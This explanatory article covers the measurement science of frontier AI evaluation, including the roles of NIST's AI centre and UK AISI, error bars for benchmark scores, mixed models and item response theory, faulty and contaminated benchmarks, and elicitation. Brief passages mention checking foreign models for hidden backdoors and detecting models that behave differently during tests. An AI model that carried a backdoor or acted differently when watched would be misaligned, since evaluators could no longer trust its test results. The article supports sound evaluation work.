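# How governments and AI companies jointly develop the measurement science of frontier AI

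## What is measurement science for AI, and who does it?

Measurement science, or metrology, is the study of how to measure something so that the result is valid and repeatable and has a stated uncertainty. Chemists, engineers and physicists have practised it for well over a century. Researchers began applying it to AI only recently, and much of their work is on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Government agencies and AI companies do a good part of this work together, because the agencies want to know what the models can do, especially where national security is at stake, and the companies have the models.

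### A score of 80%

Suppose a company reports that its new model scores 80% on a set of virology questions, and a health ministry wants to know whether the model is dangerous. The company ran an evaluation, which is any structured test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or how well its makers can restrain it. This evaluation is also a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models.

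The ministry is using the questions to find out whether the model could help someone grow or alter a virus. The property that testers set out to measure is called the construct, and the score is only evidence about it. Validity is how well a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. An 80% score might be good evidence that the model knows textbook virology but poor evidence that it could talk a novice through weeks of laboratory work, so it makes little sense to call a test valid without saying for which claim.

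Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. A language model's score can change for trivial reasons, because models usually generate answers partly at random and rewording a question can change the answer. Uncertainty is the range of values consistent with the evidence. If the company's test had 200 questions, the chance involved in which questions its writers chose gives the score of 80% a margin of error of five or six percentage points either way (at the usual 95% level), before counting other sources of error.

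The ministry should also ask how hard the company tried to bring out what the model can do. Testers call this elicitation, and they do it through prompting, tools, a larger computing budget or extra training. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. A model that scores 80% from memory might do better with a search tool and time to check its work. Weak elicitation is a serious mistake in a danger assessment because it can make a capable model look harmless.

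The score is also harder to interpret because of safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitors that limit what a deployed model will do for a user. If the company left them on during the test, some of the missing 20% may be refusals rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. If it switched them off, the 80% describes what is available to someone who has stolen the model or found a way past the filters. The ministry needs to know about both situations, and also what the same person could have done with a search engine and a good library. Evaluators use the term "uplift" for how much better people do a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have.

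### What a measurement institute does in other fields

Most industrial countries have a national measurement institute. In the United States it is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. NIST sells reference materials, which are samples with certified properties. For example, a food laboratory can analyse a jar of NIST's peanut butter and compare its results with the certified values. If the two disagree by more than their uncertainties allow, the laboratory has a problem with its instrument or method. To calibrate an instrument such as a scale, a technician compares it with a more accurate standard, which was itself compared with a better one, and so on up to the definition of the unit. Institutes also run comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same object. If the results differ by more than their stated uncertainties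 can explain, at least one laboratory has overlooked an error.

A benchmark is AI's counterpart to a measuring instrument. The counterpart to a reference material such as the peanut butter would be a model whose skill was already known, on which evaluators could check their tests. Nobody can certify such a model. The nearest substitute is an older public model with a long record of scores. If a new harness can't reproduce those scores, the harness is probably faulty. Unlike a scale, a benchmark can also become less reliable once its questions are public, because they can end up in a model's training data. A right answer may then show only that the model has seen the question. One remedy is sequestered test data, which are questions that the tester keeps secret. NIST has launched a programme, in July 2026 according to ExecutiveGov, that gives researchers a testbed built on this principle.

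Calibration has the weakest counterpart in AI, because there is no standard unit of capability to calibrate against. Evaluators instead use human baselines, the scores of experts or novices on the same tasks. These baselines help interpret a model's percentage score, but the interpretation depends on which people were tested. Comparison between laboratories has a closer counterpart. In July 2025, government institutes from several countries held a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. The analogy is still imperfect, because two laboratories that put the same model into different harnesses are, in effect, measuring two different systems.

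### The questions that CAISI calls open

NIST's AI centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has published an account of what the field does not yet know. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman complain that many evaluations lack a precise statement of what was measured, let alone of whether the measurement is valid. They list 21 items under ten headings, which they describe as an initial selection.

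About half of the items concern validity. A report may describe a model as good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured accuracy at answering maths problems, and Keller and colleagues ask how designers can close that gap. They also ask how to define and measure something as loose as AI-driven productivity, and they want designs that separate best-case or worst-case performance from average reliability. That separation matters to the ministry in the example, which can learn almost nothing from an average of 80% about how good the model's single most dangerous answer would be.

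Other questions about validity are whether a result in one domain holds in another and how well tests before release predict what happens after it. Open questions about benchmarks include how much the choice of prompt changes the score, how to detect overlap between training data and test questions, and whether publishing a benchmark helps or hampers later testing. Evaluators can now also examine a model's written reasoning or its hidden activations (the numbers inside the network while it computes), and they can have one AI system grade another. Keller and colleagues treat the proper use of both of these newer methods as unsettled.

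Other items concern what readers can conclude from a result. Some benchmark reports omit error bars. Many lack a human baseline, which is like reporting the accuracy of a diagnostic tool without saying how expert physicians do on the same cases. There is no agreed way to rank models, combine the results of different evaluations or resolve conflicts between them. Reports also often omit details that an outsider would need to judge validity.

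The remaining items are about measurement in the field. Keller and colleagues want reproducible experiments on whether AI helps people with physical tasks, such as realistic biological laboratory work. They also ask how to measure the causal effect of safeguards, how to track long exchanges between people and models, and how to bring users, subject experts and the public into the assessment.

The list is frank for an agency whose job includes testing models, but it is also very broad, with no ranking and no indication of which answers would change a decision. NIST has since taken up parts of it in separate documents. For instance, NIST summarises its report AI 800-3 as an argument that evaluators should state explicitly which statistical model they use to analyse their results. Surprisingly, elicitation has no heading of its own, although the items on prompts and on best-case performance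 come close to covering it. Two competent testers can easily get different scores from the same model on the same questions because one of them tried harder to draw out its best performance.

### Who does the work

NIST's standards and guidelines for AI are voluntary, and the agency does not license AI models. *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (NIST, 2025) lists measurement science for testing and evaluation as one of four parts of the agency's AI work, alongside fundamental research, applied research and voluntary standards. NIST also convenes a research consortium, which had over 290 members in June 2025 and has since set up task groups on different aspects of measurement.

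The AI centre inside NIST has had three names. The Biden administration announced it on 1 November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. According to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), its original mandate included standards for testing models, practices for reducing risks, the authentication of AI-generated content and the mitigation of algorithmic discrimination. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become CAISI.

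In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because of an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* gives the order's number as 14434. The order, whose text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, but the order sets no such threshold. For now its term covers exactly what federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, though the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition.

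The centre's duties seem not to have changed when it was renamed in 2026. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats wording that Keller and colleagues quote from CAISI's mandate, with "SI" in place of "AI". The duties have changed more since 2023, and no longer include algorithmic discrimination or content authentication. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. Unusually for a measurement body, it represents American interests abroad against regulation that the US government considers burdensome.

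The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is CAISI's closest counterpart. The British government launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, renamed it in February 2025 to emphasize security risks, and moved it into a new department under the prime minister in July 2026. Like CAISI, it lacks direct regulatory powers, but it is much bigger. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, while the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The two funding ratios differ, but both make the American body the smaller one, even though most of the leading developers are in the United States.

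Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies that agree on testing practice. The network, which UK AISI coordinates, grew out of a commitment at the Seoul summit of May 2024 and took its present name in December 2025. One member, the European Union's AI Office, can demand information from developers and fine them, whereas the American and British institutes depend on developers' consent.

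Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI as developers that work with the American centre. Developers test their own models throughout training and publish some of the results in a system card, which accompanies a model's release. Several also work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on safety testing. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023. Third-party evaluators, which are separate from both developers and government, also test models. One of the better known is METR, an American non-profit that tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own.

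### Why each side needs the other

A pre-deployment evaluation takes place before a model's public release, so the developer has to hand the model over, whereas a government can buy a car to crash-test from a dealer. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary. The public version is often unsuitable for testing anyway, because its safeguards hide part of what the model can do. According to NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased.

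Agencies are also short of people. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in the summer of 2026 that it is hard to recruit testing experts who could easily earn more in the private sector. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre had received $10 million a year for three successive fiscal years. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill to establish the centre in law, thought it needed closer to $100 million a year. With a tenth of that, the centre has good reason to rely on what developers already know about running their own models.

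The companies lack secret knowledge, among other things. A developer's chemists can check a model's answer about a nerve agent against the open literature, but they cannot tell whether it matches something that a weapons laboratory learned decades ago and never published. Without security clearances, they also could not write the test question. Government specialists can do both. The May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across the government can take part and give feedback through a task force that CAISI convenes.

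Companies also benefit from outside testing. Transformer reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none that CAISI found. Another benefit is common procedures. In April 2024 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on shared rules for evaluation.

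AI companies also want someone else to vouch for them. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who founded the British institute, argued in 2023 that they could not "mark their own homework". OpenAI appears to value outside testing, at least by CAISI. People familiar with the talks said that it had pressed officials to preserve the centre's power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Credibility may not be the only motive. The same report describes a struggle in which national-security officials, who might slow releases, were gaining influence over testing at CAISI's expense, and a developer could reasonably prefer the civilian agency it already knows. A tester's credibility depends partly on whether outsiders believe it would publish a bad result, and in June 2026 White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

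## How certain is a benchmark score?

The 80% score in the virology example had a margin of error of five or six percentage points. Calculating that margin in the usual way means assuming that the 200 questions are a sample from a much larger pool, and that the reader wants to know how the model would score on the whole pool. The margin is narrower for a reader who cares only about those 200 questions.

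*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected performance on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its expected performance on all the questions of that kind that the benchmark could have included. Evaluators usually estimate both with the share of right answers, so readers can't tell from a published 80% which one they meant. The error bars differ, though, and according to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises AI 800-3, evaluators should therefore state which quantity they are estimating. Many evaluators report no uncertainty at all, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes as part of the field's status quo.

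### Why extra runs help one quantity more than the other

GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 very hard science questions that many developers use. Suppose a model always solves 70% of them, solves another 20% half the time and never solves the remaining 10%. Its expected score is 80%.

The standard error measures how far an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance. The range within 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate is a 95% confidence interval. If the test were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

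If only these 198 questions matter, the one source of chance is the model's own inconsistency. When a model solves a question with probability *p*, its answers have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). That is zero for the questions it always or never solves, and 0.25 for those it solves half the time. The average variance within questions, *W*, is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. With *n* questions and *K* runs of each, the standard error for benchmark accuracy is

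$$SE_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{W}{nK}}$$

For generalized accuracy, chance also enters through the choice of questions, since another 198 from the same pool might have included more that the model never solves. The variance between questions, *B*, is the average squared distance between each question's success rate and the overall 80%, and here it comes to 0.11. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from Anthropic, adds the two parts together:

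$$SE_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/K}{n}}$$

| Runs per question | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 points | 2.8 points |
| 2 | 1.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 5 | 0.7 points | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 0.4 points | 2.4 points |

Extra runs of the same questions reduce *W* but not *B*. In this example *B* is more than two-thirds of the total, so even an unlimited number of runs would leave a standard error of 2.4 points for generalized accuracy. Adding new questions reduces both. Five runs of 198 questions produce 990 answers. If the evaluator had instead asked 990 different questions once each, the standard error would have been 1.3 points instead of 2.5.

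Whether the ministry measures benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy can change its decision. Suppose it had set a danger threshold of 75%. After one run, the interval for benchmark accuracy goes from about 77% to 83%, so the model is above the threshold, but the interval for generalized accuracy goes from about 74% to 86%, so the ministry can't be sure that it is.

Evaluators often use a single standard error for everything, dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. NIST points out that this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy (in the example, the standard error is 2.8 points when 1.6 would be enough). Treating the 990 answers as independent observations is a more dangerous mistake. It gives a standard error of 1.3 points, about half the correct figure for generalized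 accuracy. Miller warns against this because five answers to one question are not five draws from the pool of questions.

Repeating questions helps more when the model's answers vary between runs. In the example, the model gets most questions either always right or always wrong, so there is little inconsistency to average out. Miller works through a case where the model's success rates on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. In that case, two runs cut the variance for generalized accuracy by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. An evaluator needs at least two runs per question to find out which case applies, because a single run can't show whether the model would repeat its answer.

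Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words) just to reduce noise. At zero temperature, a question that the model used to solve half the time becomes one that it always solves or always fails, which moves variance out of *W* and into *B*, where extra runs can't reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the score itself. In one of the paper's examples, which uses true-or-false questions, the expected score rises from 67% to 75% when the temperature drops to zero. Some randomness can remain even then, since *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also lists hardware and the test environment among the sources of variation. When a model answers a multiple-choice question without reasoning first, a better method is to record the probability it assigned to the correct option, which eliminates *W* without extra runs.

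The evaluator chooses which quantity to report. The ministry wants to know about virology in general, so it needs generalized accuracy. A technician checking whether a new harness reproduces an old model's scores on the same questions needs benchmark accuracy. The weak point of generalized accuracy is the pool of questions, which Miller describes as hypothetical, infinite and unseen. Experts write the questions that occur to them and editors keep some, so a benchmark is not a random sample of all possible questions. The standard error accounts for chance in which questions are drawn, but not for the possibility that the pool differs from the problems people face in practice.

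Both kinds of accuracy are averages, and neither gives the chance that a model will succeed at least once in several attempts. Evaluators call this chance pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. It matters when a single success is enough to do harm. In the example, pass@5 is about 89%, while the chance of being right all five times is about 71%. Measuring such quantities directly takes many trials, but *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reports a statistical method that uses five trials per task and comes close to a reference based on 80 trials per task.

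The factor of 1.96 relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, accept this approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions but argue that it gives inadequate error bars on small, specialised ones. At the extreme, a model that solves ten tasks out of ten gets a standard error of zero, even though ten tasks can't prove that it never fails. The example has only 198 questions, so the warning applies and the intervals are approximate.

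### Related questions and paired comparisons

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. A reading test may ask several questions about one passage, and a multilingual test may ask the same question in ten languages. A model that misunderstands the passage is likely to get several answers wrong together, so the group contains less information than the same number of unrelated questions. Social scientists handle this with a clustered standard error. Miller adopts the method for benchmarks, with a formula that amounts to

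$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

To find *D* for a cluster *c*, the analyst subtracts the benchmark's average score from the score on each question in the cluster and adds up the differences. If the scores in a cluster are unrelated, positive and negative differences tend to cancel out, and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error. If the scores always rise and fall together, the differences don't cancel, and each cluster counts as a single question.

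The correction can be large. Miller applied it to results from Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, it tripled from 0.44 to 1.34. It hardly changed on RACE-H, another reading test. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was unusual in 2024 for including confidence intervals, but Miller thought the ones for reading comprehension were probably too narrow because they ignored the clusters.

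People who read benchmark results usually want to compare models. If both models answered the same questions, an analyst should subtract one score from the other question by question and find the standard error of those differences. Models tend to struggle with the same questions, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Miller gives the relation, where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions:

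$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

If two models of about the level in the example are each run once, each has a standard error of 2.8 points for generalized accuracy. Without pairing, the standard error of the difference is 4.0 points, and one model must lead by nearly eight points for the gap to be statistically significant. With a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error to 2.8 points, and a lead of 5.6 points is enough. For benchmark accuracy, the required lead is 4.4 points with or without pairing, because the questions are fixed and there is no sampling error from choosing them for pairing to cancel. A five-point lead is therefore enough to show that a model is better on these 198 questions, but not that it is better at questions of this kind in general. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly in one kind of accuracy and not in the other.

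Evaluators can calculate in advance the smallest difference in scores that a test can detect. Miller calculates that on a test of 198 questions with evenly spread difficulty, two models must differ by 13.2 points for a single run to detect the difference four times out of five. With ten runs per question, that falls to 7.5 points. Detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions even without any variation in a model's answers between runs, so Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks. Developers often announce leads of two or three points on much shorter tests.

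### The mixed model

Keller and colleagues also recommend a technique that other fields have used for a long time and AI evaluators rarely use, the generalized linear mixed model. It estimates how capable each AI model is and how hard each question is at the same time. In a textbook version for right-or-wrong answers, the equation is

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \beta_m + u_i, \qquad u_i \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

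The term *p*, with subscripts *m* and *i*, is the probability that AI model *m* solves question *i*. The left-hand side converts this probability into log-odds, which can take any value, so no sum on the right can produce a probability below 0 or above 1. This conversion makes the statistical model "generalized". The term *β* is the capability of AI model *m*. Statisticians call it a fixed effect because the analyst estimates a separate value for each AI model. The term *u* is the easiness of question *i*. It is a random effect, meaning the analyst treats the easiness values as draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. A statistical model with both kinds of effect is called "mixed".

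An AI model with *β* = 1.39 solves a question of average difficulty 80% of the time and a harder question, with *u* = −1.39, half the time. Generalized accuracy is the average of these probabilities over the whole bell curve. If *σ* is 2, it is about 70% rather than 80%, because a capable AI model's chance of success falls more on the hard questions than it can rise on the easy ones.

This equation assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve, that every AI model finds the same questions hard (unless the analyst adds a term to let that vary), and that each answer is independent of the others once the probability is given. Analysts can extend the equation to fit a test's design. For example, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses one random effect per prompt to handle repeated runs of the same prompt under different conditions.

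Keller and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data and on 22 frontier models, using three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). In the GPQA-Diamond results that NIST shows, the mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages but had the narrowest confidence intervals. Averaging repeated runs gave wider intervals, and the simple formula gave the widest.

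The mixed model also showed that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were harder for these 22 models than physics or biology questions. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST suggests that different things may be hard for people and models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. An unusual difficulty estimate can also help an evaluator find a faulty question.

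Tasks with the same average score can differ in how consistently models answer them, as two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show. In "Penguins in a Table" a model answers word problems about small tables, and in "Formal Fallacies" it decides whether an argument is logically valid. A subset of the tested models averaged about 83% on both. They answered the penguin questions fairly consistently, solving some and failing others, but were more likely to change their answer to the same fallacy question from one run to the next. By the formulas above, an evaluator should spend a limited budget on new questions for the penguin task, whereas repeated runs would help more on the fallacies.

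The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions. NIST claims the gain in precision for mixed models that are "well specified", and notes that the method provides some ways to check this. The bell curve is probably the assumption most worth checking. In the worked example, 80% of the questions are ones the model always or never solves, and a bell curve can approximate that pattern only if *σ* is very large.

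### UK AISI's hierarchical Bayesian approach

UK AISI's researchers reached a similar method in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), but their main difficulty was small tests. One task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run, so evaluators may have fewer than 20 results, too few to rely on the central limit theorem.

HiBayES is Bayesian, so the analyst begins with a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing any results. Updating the prior with the data gives a posterior, which is the probability of each value given those results. The analyst can then state the probability that a model's true success rate is above a danger threshold. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a 25% threshold, where it would be odd to regard a score of 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky.

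The method is also hierarchical. Runs belong to questions, questions to benchmarks, and benchmarks to broader domains such as coding or reasoning. It estimates all the levels together and pulls each group's estimate towards the average of related groups, most strongly where there is little data. Thousands of results from related benchmarks can therefore inform the estimate for a benchmark with only ten.

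Luettgau and colleagues demonstrated HiBayES on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model's estimated success rate was 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. Pooling all the answers would give an overall score of about 78%, mainly because there were more reasoning questions. The overall HiBayES estimate was midway between the two domains, with a wide interval. It gives each domain equal weight instead of each question, so it measures something different from the pooled score and isn't necessarily a better summary. An evaluator ought to state which weighting they chose, just as they ought to state whether they are reporting benchmark or generalized accuracy.

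The Bayesian analysis and conventional significance tests found much the same differences between the same model and GPT-4o on individual benchmarks, as one would expect with so many questions. The argument for HiBayES is stronger for small tests, but the prior also matters more there. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the spread between domains had a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which is at most 2.5 percentage points. The real gap was 37 points, and thousands of answers were enough to outweigh the prior. With only ten answers per domain, the prior would have pulled the two estimates too close together. Luettgau and colleagues call such priors mildly informative and reply to critics that a stated prior is at least open to scrutiny. They also recommend checking what a prior implies before using it.

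One of their rules is to treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is harder to accept, since an interval can be wide simply because the evaluator has hardly tested the model, which is no evidence that the two are equally good.

Luettgau and colleagues also found the all-or-nothing pattern in real data when they ran four models on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with ten repeats per task. On most tasks, a model succeeded either every time or never. They consider an ordinary binomial model a poor fit for such data, and instead use one that gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which can concentrate near 0 and 100%.

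### Item response theory and its critics

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, is a close relative of the mixed model. In the common two-parameter version, which *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) recommends as a foundation for testing AI, the probability of a right answer is

$$p_{mi} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m - b_i)}}$$

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If every question has a discrimination of 1, this is the same equation as the mixed model above, with *b* equal to −*u*.

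Researchers use the method to rank models, select a short set of informative questions and find bad ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies it to up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks, partly to detect models that behave differently during tests. CAISI has also used it in an evaluation of a Chinese model, according to Costa's *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026).

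The discrimination parameter changes what "ability" means. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if one of them fails on questions that discriminate more strongly. That may be reasonable, but it means the ability estimate is not a success rate.

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They argue that AI benchmarks often depart from the conditions of human testing, for which statisticians designed the standard tools. An exam board may have thousands of candidates and a few dozen questions. Jiang and colleagues describe AI evaluations as having fewer test-takers, far more questions, and abilities that may be skewed or clustered. On a benchmark with 198 questions, evaluators using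 the two-parameter version must estimate 396 question parameters from the answers of only 22 models. The models also aren't independent, because developers release them in families. According to Costa's summary of the simulation evidence, small, clustered or non-normal samples of models can make both the question estimates and the rankings unstable.

The usual assumption that ability follows a bell curve can fail for people too. In *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?*, Lee (2026) fitted models to 504 data sets with and without this assumption. Reliability usually changed little when Lee held the question estimates fixed, but refitting the whole model made a larger difference in some data sets. Departures from a bell curve were larger in several areas of attitude, emotion and behaviour, although this difference shrank in like-for-like comparisons. If the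 pattern carries over to AI, it would be a bigger problem for safety benchmarks, which measure tendencies, than for tests of knowledge.

The criticism applies less directly to the mixed model in the form given above, because each AI model has its own fixed effect. The analyst therefore assumes nothing about how abilities are distributed, and the bell curve describes the 198 questions rather than the 22 models. The criticism applies more to the difficulty estimates. Chemistry was the hardest part of GPQA-Diamond for 22 models from one period, and the ranking of subjects might differ with another set of models.

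All these methods except the simplest error bars need the result for each question, but many developers publish only the total. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing these detailed results should be standard. Miller asks only that developers who compare models publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the scores. Outsiders could then judge whether a claimed lead is real without developers revealing any of the questions.

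## Does a test measure what it claims to measure?

An error bar only accounts for chance variation. If the answer key is wrong, or the model has already seen the questions, the score will be off in the same direction however often the evaluator repeats the test. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its designers had in mind. Extra runs cannot improve it, so evaluators have to look at the questions, the grading and what the model did during the test.

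### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a programming benchmark with 500 problems, taken from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and that the rest of the program still works. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024 after asking engineers to remove bad problems from an older one. Three people reviewed each of the 1,699 candidates.

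By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were responsible for the remaining failures, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

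The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was that the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests require a function named `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one description mentions a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests check for three because the original programmer had fixed all three at once.

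OpenAI chose the 138 problems because a strong model had trouble with them, so the fault rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. Even so, the 59.4% that were faulty amount to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved everything else and none of these would score about 84%, so the leading models had little room left to improve. This selection also made OpenAI unlikely to find the opposite fault, a test so lenient that it accepts a wrong fix.

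OpenAI advised other developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the advice later in 2026. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an AI-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and that human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If that is right, a model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. On others, a model could have guessed or remembered the detail that the tests demand.

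Tests written by experts can still contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote and vetted for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives a final figure of 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a post on a marketing firm's blog, says that scores rose on the corrected set while the ranking of models hardly changed. If so, the errors affected estimates of how good the models were more than comparisons between them.

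The remedy in both cases was a joint review by AI systems and people, which OpenAI says is far cheaper than it was a short time ago. OpenAI also wants experienced programmers to write new tasks specifically for testing AI models, since each test in a project's history was written to check a particular fix. But repairing a benchmark changes the measurement, so evaluators can't simply treat the old and new scores as one series. Costa compared seven models on two versions of METR's time-horizon test, which estimates the length of task a model can complete. When one model's horizon was twice another's on the old version, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on the new one.

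### Questions the model has already seen

Public benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data, which evaluators call contamination. SWE-bench is vulnerable because its problems come from public code projects that many developers use to train models.

OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly call for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the project being tested, might have added such a parameter around version 4.1. Faulty tasks and contamination make each other worse here, because a test that no one could pass by skill alone favors a model that has seen the answer.

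To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the solution and up to 15 turns to draw out details, while other models graded the answers and checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced some solutions or task descriptions. Given only a task's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact code change. OpenAI also found evidence that models do better on tasks they have seen, but it doesn't estimate how many points this adds to a score, so nobody can correct the old results for it.

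Benchmark authors can protect their questions with a password or mark them with a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps developers find the questions and filter them out of their training data. Both methods work only if developers take care to exclude the questions. Private questions are safer, and a later section describes how testers share them. OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model could reproduce a complete solution word for word. But about 30% of that benchmark's tasks turned out to be broken, so low contamination doesn't make a test valid.

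### Too little effort to bring out the skill

Contamination raises a score, whereas weak elicitation lowers it. Britain's AISI published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* in July 2025. The paper starts from the view that evaluators must test dangerous capabilities at the upper limit of what a model can do. An elicitation experiment compares different prompts, tools and other methods on the same tasks. The usual precaution is to choose the best method on one set of tasks and report its score on another, because the best of fifty prompts scores highest partly by luck.

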